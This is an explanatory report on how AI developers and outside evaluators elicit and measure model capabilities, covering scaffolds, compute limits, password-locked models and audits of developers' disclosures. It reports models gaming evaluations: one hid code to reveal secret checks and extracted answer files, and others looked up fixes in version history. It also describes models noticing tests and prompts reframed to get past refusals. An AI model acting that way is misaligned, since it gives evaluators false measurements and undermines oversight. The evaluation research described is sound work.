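# Sharing elicitation and measurement methods for AI evaluation between developers

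## What evaluation know-how consists of and who holds it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to inform a decision about the model. The companies that train the most advanced models (here "developers", also called "labs") routinely evaluate a new model before they release it. Outside evaluators, which are nonprofits, firms and state institutes that test models they did not build, often do so too. The findings can affect whether a model is released to the public, who may use it and with what safeguards. In late September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document that commits them to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

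A model's score on an evaluation depends on the tester as well as the model. The same model may fail a task when asked once in plain words, but complete it when given better instructions, a few tools and time to check its work. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score with the method in use and its score with the best known method. Evaluation know-how is everything a team needs to run an evaluation well, from code and settings to the judgement of experienced staff. Outsiders see only part of it. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe that evaluators make many choices that can affect a result and rarely explain them in full.

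### One test, from task to score

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it can find security faults in software. A model with that ability would help defenders repair programs and help criminals break into them, so the developer has to decide how much of it to offer the public. A tester gets the job. (The test and its numbers are invented. The choices are ones that real testers face.)

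She starts by collecting 100 small programs, each with one known fault, and asks the model for an input that makes the program crash. If she takes the faults from public databases, the model may have seen the fixes during training, and a high score would then reflect memory rather than skill. This presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination. If her instructions omit something the scoring depends on, such as where to save the answer, even a capable model fails. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a rule of thumb in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Anthropic also advises keeping a working solution to each task to prove that the task can be solved, and says that a success rate of zero over many attempts is more often a sign of a broken task than of an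 incapable model.

Next she divides the programs. She will improve her method by trial and error, and if she tuned it on the same programs that produce the final score, that score would overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from a network of state institutes in nine countries and the European Union, suggests two to five items for free experiment, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run, as a starting point that evaluators should adapt. She sets aside 4 programs for experiment, 72 for tuning and 24 that she will not look at until the method is fixed.

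Two pieces of software, the harness and the scaffold, sit between her and the model. The harness presents the tasks, runs the model on them, and records and scores the results. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. Without a scaffold, the model reads the program's text and answers once, whereas a scaffold lets it compile the program, run it, see whether it crashed, take notes and try something else, roughly as a human would. (Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness".) The resulting score is for the model and the scaffold together.

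Testers also need to know how to write the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. A model may refuse to attack a program but comply if the prompt says the task is a security review. The prompt can also explain how the tools work, or ask the model to list the suspicious parts of the code before it tries anything. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes more elaborate techniques, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another.

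A model's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are scored. If the model has a probability p of success on each attempt at a given program, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators write as pass@k. With p = 0.2, that is 20% for one attempt and about 89% for ten. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is p^k, which for the same p falls below 1% by the third attempt. Pass@k suits a criminal who can see whether a program crashed and needs only one success, while a company that sells automatic code review cares more about pass^k. An average success rate of 20% across programs is not enough to predict the result of ten attempts, because the model might solve a fifth of the programs every time and the rest never, in which case nine more attempts would add nothing. Telling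 these cases apart requires item-level results, which are the results on each individual task.

The tester can also limit computation by setting how long the model reasons before it acts and how much text it may produce on one program before the harness cuts it off. More computation generally helps and always costs more money. Standard evaluations cap computation, as UK AISI notes, so most scores depend on a limit that someone chose.

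If the model still refuses, or uses the tools clumsily, she can train it further on examples of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, counts such training among the methods of what its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls "maximal capability" evaluations. These look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability, typically before the developer adds safeguards. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product cannot do this training.

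The grader is the part of the harness that determines whether an attempt passed. Here it can be a short program that runs the model's input on the original software and on a repaired copy, and counts a success if the original crashes and the copy does not. This check needs few resources and gives the same result every time. But if the model finds a second, real fault that nobody knew about, both versions crash and the program counts the attempt as a failure. If the tester had asked for a written account of the fault, she would need a human expert or another language model as the grader. NAAIMES advises checking a model grader against human judgements on a sample.

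The first score on the tuning programs is low, and she cannot tell why from the number alone. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a low pass rate need not indicate a lack of ability, since a model may fail because it refused, could not use its tools, or hit a bug in the test. So she reads transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. In one, the model declined on ethical grounds at the second step. In another, the scaffold had cut off the end of the instructions. Elsewhere the model used up its whole allowance on one harmless function, and in many runs it reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion. Only this last kind of failure is good evidence of the model's limits, and she needs to repair the method to address the others.

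Evaluators need to read the transcripts of successful runs too, since the model may have come across the repaired copy on the test machine. Anthropic saw something similar in internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left over from earlier trials. A transcript may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested. This awareness may change its behaviour. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report remarks that suggest it, and adds that a model that makes no such remarks may still have noticed the test.

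The evaluator repairs what she can, repeats the tuning runs and the reading, and has to decide when to stop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends working from a specific threat rather than an adversary with unlimited resources. The threat might be someone who abuses a public service, or a thief who has stolen the model but has little computing power to train it further. This narrows the question but leaves open how ingenious to assume the thief is, and in practice the time available may determine when she stops. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, a staff member at the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, describes at least 20 as often necessary.

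Finally, she runs the fixed method on the 24 programs she held back. The model solves 9, which gives a headline figure of 37.5%. With so few programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 57%.

### What a low score is worth

If the developer had decided in advance to restrict the model to vetted users if it solved more than half the programs, a score of 9 out of 24 would mean releasing it to everyone. If another team with a better scaffold would have got 15 out of 24 from the same model, their result would have led to the restriction. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, and a criminal who finds the better scaffold after release could use it. A poorly run test can make a dangerous model look safe, so even people who never read an evaluation report have a stake in how well the tester did her work.

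A high score is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a low one. If the model produced working attacks, and nobody finds contamination or cheating, then it can produce them. A low score supports the claim that it can't only to the extent that the elicitation was good. The tester is badly placed to judge this herself, because if she used the best method she knows, she will see no elicitation gap. The gap shows when somebody with a better method tests the same model or tells her about the method. Experiments are needed to find out how large it tends to be. The difficulty of seeing the gap from inside one team seems to be the strongest reason for sharing know-how between teams, and it holds even if every team is honest. Some teams may not be honest, and Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems in a good light.

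### Code, instructions and experience

The choices in the invented test differ in how easily one team could pass them to another.

| Choice | Can go out as code | Can go out as instructions | Rests on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The programs and the test environment | How to write, check and divide tasks | A sense of which faults attackers would look for |
| Tools and scaffold | The scaffold itself | Which tools to offer, and why | Seeing that a tool confuses this particular model |
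| Prompt | The final wording | Techniques to try | Knowing what to try next |
| Attempts and computation | The settings | How to choose and report them | Guessing whether a larger allowance would pay |
| Further training | Training scripts and examples | When training is in order | Telling a missing skill from a bad habit |
| Scoring | The grader | How to check it against human verdicts | Suspecting that it rejects good answers |
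| Transcripts | Search and display tools | A list of known kinds of failure | Recognising a strange run |
| Stopping | Little or nothing | A minimum of effort | Judging that no easy gain is left |

Code is the easiest part to copy, and much of it is already public. UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for building and running evaluations, in May 2024, and in June 2026 it released a guide to the supporting infrastructure, such as isolated computers for running untrusted code and control of calls to model providers. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute describes much of this supporting work as "invisible, rarely documented" and says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch. Even complete code leaves out the prompts that failed, and knowing them would save the next team weeks. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to record the settings they discarded,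 and UK AISI has its own researchers report negative results to one another.

Written instructions can include the reasons for a choice. UK AISI's checklist covers choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing glaring failures and exhausting a range of prompts before giving up. The institute also calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and leaves its more intuitive side to evolving norms and a working group. Some of what the checklist leaves out is probably tacit knowledge, which people use but have not or cannot put into words.

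### Who holds it

Developers appear to hold the most evaluation know-how. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues place much of the necessary expertise and data in the private sector. They say developers have the model access that demanding methods require, but also a conflict of interest in testing their own products. A developer can also train the model further or run it without safeguards. Even within a company, the know-how is spread across teams. At Anthropic, dedicated teams own the core infrastructure, while subject experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. Know-how also differs between companies. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members often take different approaches to outside assessment, and that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities. There are therefore probably several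 bodies of know-how rather than one, with overlaps that nobody has mapped.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and SecureBio have specialised skills and, in some cases, experience with models from several developers. The whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes both the model's owner and the evaluator as having information that they may need to keep from each other. An evaluator's unpublished test questions are one example, since a developer that had them could train a model on them.

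State institutes can work with classified material, which matters for weapons-related tests. Thurnherr and colleagues count independence from developers among the institutes' strengths and expense among their weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead collects and documents its members' practices. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) refer to its technical reports on risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessments.

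### Four routes

Open publication makes know-how available to everyone, including newcomers, people who want to misuse models, and companies whose training data may absorb the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on ISED's website, recommends openness by default, except for hazardous datasets, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that would lose their value if published. Publication can also be partial for more ordinary reasons. METR's *autonomy evals guide* offers public tasks, a protocol and a workbench with limited functions, and invites anyone testing at scale to ask about the full infrastructure.

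Members of a closed group can share more detail because they know who is listening. ISED's post provides for this with a middle tier of disclosure to "trusted actors", between what the public sees and what the model's developer sees. Some groups are fairly wide. The US agency NIST reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted members of the state institutes' network and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 to compare practices in automated evaluation. The network met again in Seoul in 2026, with industry and civil society present, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A group made up only of developers could presumably share more detail, but it would exclude everyone else.

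A third possibility is an intermediary that works with several developers. An evaluator that has tested models from two companies knows things about each company's scaffolds and failure modes that the other doesn't, and it can apply the general lessons at the next company without revealing their source. How much it may reuse from one company at another depends on what it has promised to keep confidential. The evaluator also depends on the companies' goodwill. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

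Finally, know-how spreads when people change jobs or visit other organisations. Only this route can transfer experience in full, because someone who has learned to read a strange transcript takes that ability with them. The field is so small that this happens without planning. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR works out of a research centre that also hosts staff of AI developers. A newer and more deliberate form is the embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September 2026 with Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The two companies' press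 releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

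## Experiments on how far the method changes the result

### The gap as a formula

Write S(m) for the score a model gets on a fixed set of tasks with method m, where "method" covers everything from the prompt to the computing allowance. If K is the set of known methods, the elicitation gap of method m is

G(m) = max S(k) − S(m), with the maximum taken over every k in K.

For a safety decision, the relevant maximum is over every method that could exist, including those not yet invented. K contains only some of these methods, so G(m) is a lower bound on how far the measured score falls short of what the model could do. Inventing a better method raises G(m) without changing the model, and no amount of testing can show that the true shortfall is zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, therefore treats a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method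 as a claim about one test configuration.

The formula needs a limit on what counts as a method, or the maximum would go to whichever method leaks the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. The limit matters in coding tests, where a model may be able to look up the answers. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, checked how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had solved the software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, and found that in 63% of its successes the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the version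 history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model lost even more, so the result doesn't look like an attack on a competitor. The 14 points Opus lost had come from looking up fixes, so they should not count towards the gap.

A smaller complication is that testers estimate S(m) from a limited number of runs, so if they try twenty methods and report the best, its score will often be partly luck. The lower bound holds for the underlying success rates, but a gap computed from raw scores can be too large. Scoring the chosen method on held-back tasks, like the 24 programs in the invented test, guards against this.

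### Early estimates of the gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put many techniques on one scale. Five points on a maths test aren't comparable to five points on a reading test, so the paper converts each improvement into training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique improved that score as much as five times the training computation would have.

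Toolformer, one of their examples, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further, on a small scale) to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so they put Toolformer's gain at more than 20. This figure is a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than just matching it, and many of their other figures are lower bounds for the same reason. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, but some techniques greatly increased the computation needed to run the model. One, which generated 100 solutions and had a second model choose among them, increased it about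 200 times.

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from published papers rather than running their own experiments. They usually used the paper that had introduced the technique, which presumably tested it where it worked well. The gains were also often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain above 3,900 on tests of instruction following and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the general picture. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so current models routinely reason step by step and call tools. The figures therefore show how much ability was unused in the models of 2023, but they are a poor guide to the gap today.

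METR (2024) held a simple scaffold fixed and tested successive versions of GPT-4 in it on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved 30%. That improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. To improve the June version's score, METR then added tools, rewrote prompts and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

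METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It noted that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the jump from 5% may be overstated. It also noted that it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so a team with full access might have got well past 38%. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, which suggests that an outsider can accidentally lower a model's score as well as fail to raise it.

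### Models with a planted ability

METR could not know whether 38% was close to the limit, because nobody knows the limit of a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models whose limit they knew. They fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password was the ceiling, and the score without it was the floor. Acting as an evaluator who doesn't know the password, they measured how much of the gap between the two scores each elicitation technique recovered. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

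The researchers first fine-tuned the locked model on correct worked answers. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden ability, while MMLU took a few hundred. When they had locked one model on both code and maths, examples from either subject also unlocked the other, even if each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model improved but stayed well below its full performance, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

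Their other techniques used no worked answers, only a check on whether an answer was right. In one, the model produced 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code and in explaining faults. It did much worse in maths, because the weak model that the locked one imitated hardly ever found a correct solution, so there was little to reinforce. They also reported difficulty getting PPO, a common training algorithm, to work, which a results table would not usually show.

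This result may not fully carry over to real models. The researchers hid the abilities with a short round of fine-tuning, which may be unusually easy to undo. In a check with very small models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. Real hidden abilities may also be more deeply ingrained, or depend on context in more complicated ways than the presence of a password. Finally, the experiment covers only what a prompt could in principle bring out, not what tools or a scaffold would add.

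Within those limits, an evaluator who can train the model and has a few excellent worked answers can probably close this kind of gap with little effort. An evaluator who lacks either is less able to close it. Few people can write worked answers for a test of weapons-related skills, and nobody can write them for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize publishes. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize kept its harness plain so that models from different companies would face the same conditions.

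In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its staff read the records of play and found two causes of the low score in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and replace old history with a summary. When OpenAI enabled both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

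OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since run a similar comparison on non-public games with a newer model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only what it writes in its notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for preserving reasoning and summarising history. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at each reasoning-length setting.

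| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two harnesses' best results is 37 points, and at low effort it is 80. The effort setting greatly affects the result with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the other, so a tester who had studied effort with only one harness would have drawn a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

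ARC Prize reports both numbers because they have different uses. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The second number is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what the model can do when customers use it. The two are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official 30.16%. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison holds only if both scores come from the same games.

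ARC Prize could use OpenAI's feature and measure its effect even though it cannot read the reasoning that the feature preserves. So a developer can apparently share a working method without revealing everything inside it.

### Scaffolds that made no difference

A developer's own tools do not always get better results from its models. In February, METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. METR's simplest scaffold only lets the model act, see the result and act again. Neither product did better than METR's defaults for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. An older comparison found a large difference between low and high elicitation. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a forecasting study cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) gave 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with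 high.

In the ARC-AGI-3 results, the choice of harness changed the stronger model's score by more points than the weaker one's. This doesn't fit the hypothesis that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* starts from, which is that elicitation matters less as models improve because a capable model needs less help. The size of the gap between methods may depend mostly on whether the plain method leaves out something the task needs. A puzzle game that lasts hundreds of moves needs memory, and the Standard harness left the model to manage that through its notes.

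A result for ability does not automatically carry over to behaviour. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in four configurations on safety benchmarks, with 62,808 runs in total, and found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

### Computation and machines

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of computation more systematically in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper mostly by UK AISI staff. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than testers usually do. Every run used the same scaffold, which summarised earlier history when context space ran short and let the model submit multiple answers. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right.

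The larger allowance added about 12 points each on FrontierMath (research-level maths problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). It added 1.3 points on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 0.3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a medical test. Gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because testers already give those benchmarks generous allowances. The 12-point gains are averages that varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. With large allowances, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a tester who keeps last year's limit may understate this year's model by more than last year's.

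McFadyen and colleagues call their protocol a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. To check whether scores were still rising, they compared scores at the full token allowance with those at half of it (a token is a word or part of a word). On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the protocol's scoring is lenient, because it counts a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, most scores fell. As with pass@k, the right rule depends on who is using the model, because some users, such as patients asking for medical advice, often can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

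The machine that runs the test also affects the score. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and traced the mismatch to memory. Their system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded its specified memory, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), they ran the same Claude model with six resource settings, and the score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the unlimited one. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra mostly prevented crashes and the score barely moved. Beyond that, the model began to succeed with approaches that strict limits rule out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

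Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It adds that a developer can reserve machines for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. Chance alone produces differences of similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 is far outside this range, but METR's 8-point difference in 2024 is not.

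### One model, three time horizons

In all these cases the testers agreed on what counted as a success. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on that agreement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or broke the task's rules. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it put hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret checks, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

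With the same runs, METR (2026) got three results:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. There is a case for each rule. A model that cheated has not shown that it can do the task honestly, but it might be able to, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the runs out avoids that error but discards all the data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding a bug as equivalent to many hours of engineering, although finding bugs that the test's designers missed is also a skill that matters for safety. METR did not consider any of the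 three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which would make the cheating rate depend partly on the method too.

Although its own measurement failed, METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was testing. OpenAI had also supplied a setup guide to its Codex harness, written for outside assessors, so METR did receive some of the developer's know-how.

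### Fifty tasks and two methods

Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 50 tasks. The first team's method solves 20 and the second team's solves 30, which is 40% against 60%. If the teams exchange only their totals, the usual calculation treats the two results as independent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.098,

and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval of 20 points plus or minus 19. The second method might be better by 39 points or by 1.

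Now suppose they exchange item-level results. It turns out that both methods solved the same 18 tasks, the second alone solved 12, the first alone solved 2, and 18 defeated both. The tasks on which the methods agree tell us nothing about which is better, so the uncertainty comes from the 14 on which they differ. With b tasks solved only by the second method, c only by the first and n in total, the standard error is

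√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(14 − 100/50) / 50 ≈ 0.069.

The interval is now plus or minus 14, so the second method is better by somewhere between 6 and 34 points. To get the same precision from totals alone, the teams would need about 100 tasks instead of 50. (With only 14 differences the formula is approximate, but an exact test agrees. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.)

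Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. The same totals could arise with no overlap, if the second method solved 30 tasks and the first solved the other 20. The paired interval would then be plus or minus 27 percentage points. At the other extreme, if the second method solved everything the first did and 10 more tasks, the interval would be plus or minus 11 points. Two teams that have only the totals can't tell which case applies.

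The item-level results also raise the estimate of what the model can do. Between them, the methods solved 32 tasks, or 64%, more than either did alone. If the tester can combine the methods, the first team's gap is 24 points, and the second team, which had no reason to suspect a gap, has one of 4 points. The 4-point gap rests on two tasks, and given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs, both could be luck. Repeating the tasks a few times would show whether they were.

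The list of the 12 tasks is probably the most useful part for a team that wants to improve its method. If they all involve long sessions, the first team should look at how its scaffold handles memory. If they all need a large software package, it should look at the machine. ARC Prize could make this kind of comparison because it had run both harnesses itself. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, a difference that could not be calculated from total scores alone.

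### Methods that stay private

None of these experiments tests a method that a developer keeps to itself, such as any prompts, training data or graders it uses only for internal tests of dangerous abilities. The closest evidence is mixed. Claude Code and Codex, which are sold publicly, gave no advantage over METR's scaffolds. The settings that tripled Sol's score were features of a public service, and ARC Prize had deliberately left them out, so the 25-point difference shows more about the limits of a plain harness than about the benefit of a secret method.

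The published cases may also be a biased sample. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because a low score puzzled it, and a company would want a high score on that test. A developer would welcome a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, so it would have less reason to look for a fault in the harness. If so, investigations like OpenAI's are least likely to reveal gaps on the most important tests.

Directly measuring the gap between a developer's method and an outside evaluator's seems feasible. Each could run its own best method several times on the same held-back tasks, then exchange only a list of which runs passed. This would give a paired estimate of the gap without either having to describe its method. They could also use the password design, with the developer planting a harmless ability in a model and the evaluator trying to recover it. This would provide a known ceiling, which real models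 lack. If the list showed a dozen tasks that only the developer's method solved, the evaluator would know that it was missing something and roughly where, but would still have to ask the developer what it was.

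## Audits of what developers publish about their methods

Developers publish two kinds of document about their tests of dangerous abilities. A system card, or model report, accompanies a new model and gives its test results. A safety framework is a standing policy on which risks the company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if the results are bad. Several outsiders have compared these documents across companies. Their audits are good evidence of how much developers disclose about elicitation, but much weaker evidence of how well they do it.

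### Basic methods in 2024

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, checked several developers' evaluation reports against a list of good practices. He ranked Google DeepMind first, with OpenAI and Anthropic close behind and Meta far below. He endorsed this ranking only weakly, partly because he had not worked out which of the companies' tests were good. He accepted that developers might keep elicitation techniques secret to preserve an advantage, but thought this did not yet matter because the elicitation in their tests of dangerous abilities seemed quite basic and did not appear to use powerful secret techniques.

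He later corrected one of his entries. He had credited Anthropic with using chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers), based on the company's documents and conversations with its staff. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its evaluations had used neither this technique nor the practice of keeping the best of several answers. The disclosure fits his view that the elicitation was basic, but it also means he had been wrong about an elementary technique despite reading carefully and having contacts inside the company.

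### Reports from spring 2025

His follow-up, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, appeared in June 2025, after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. His main complaint was that the companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, for example, o3 matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its danger threshold but had not crossed it, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Without knowing this, a reader can't tell whether closing an elicitation gap would have changed OpenAI's decision.

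On elicitation itself, AI Lab Watch considers a systematic analysis impossible from public information, and offers some examples that it openly calls cherry-picked:

| Test | Developer's first score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR |
| A set of hacking tests, a Meta model | 5% | 100%, by other researchers |
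| Google DeepMind's AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72, by Google DeepMind |

Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own RE-Bench test. This was 0.03 more than its predecessor, a much smaller difference than the 0.30 between the predecessor's scores in Anthropic's and METR's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so some of the 0.30 may come from differences in set-up rather than in the testers' skill. In the Google DeepMind case, only the scoring changed, because the company recalculated its result to give the model several attempts instead of one. Even with better elicitation, Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, as Meta had concluded, although Meta's own test could not support that conclusion.

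In each of these cases, a second score revealed the problem, either because someone outside the company had tested the same model on the same tasks or because the company had scored its own test twice. A reader with only the original report would have had little reason to doubt the reported 0.21 or 5%.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and their level and type of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard that developers didn't yet have when they wrote them.

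### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the standing safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a seven-step scale on which 10% means a bare mention, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means exemplary. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

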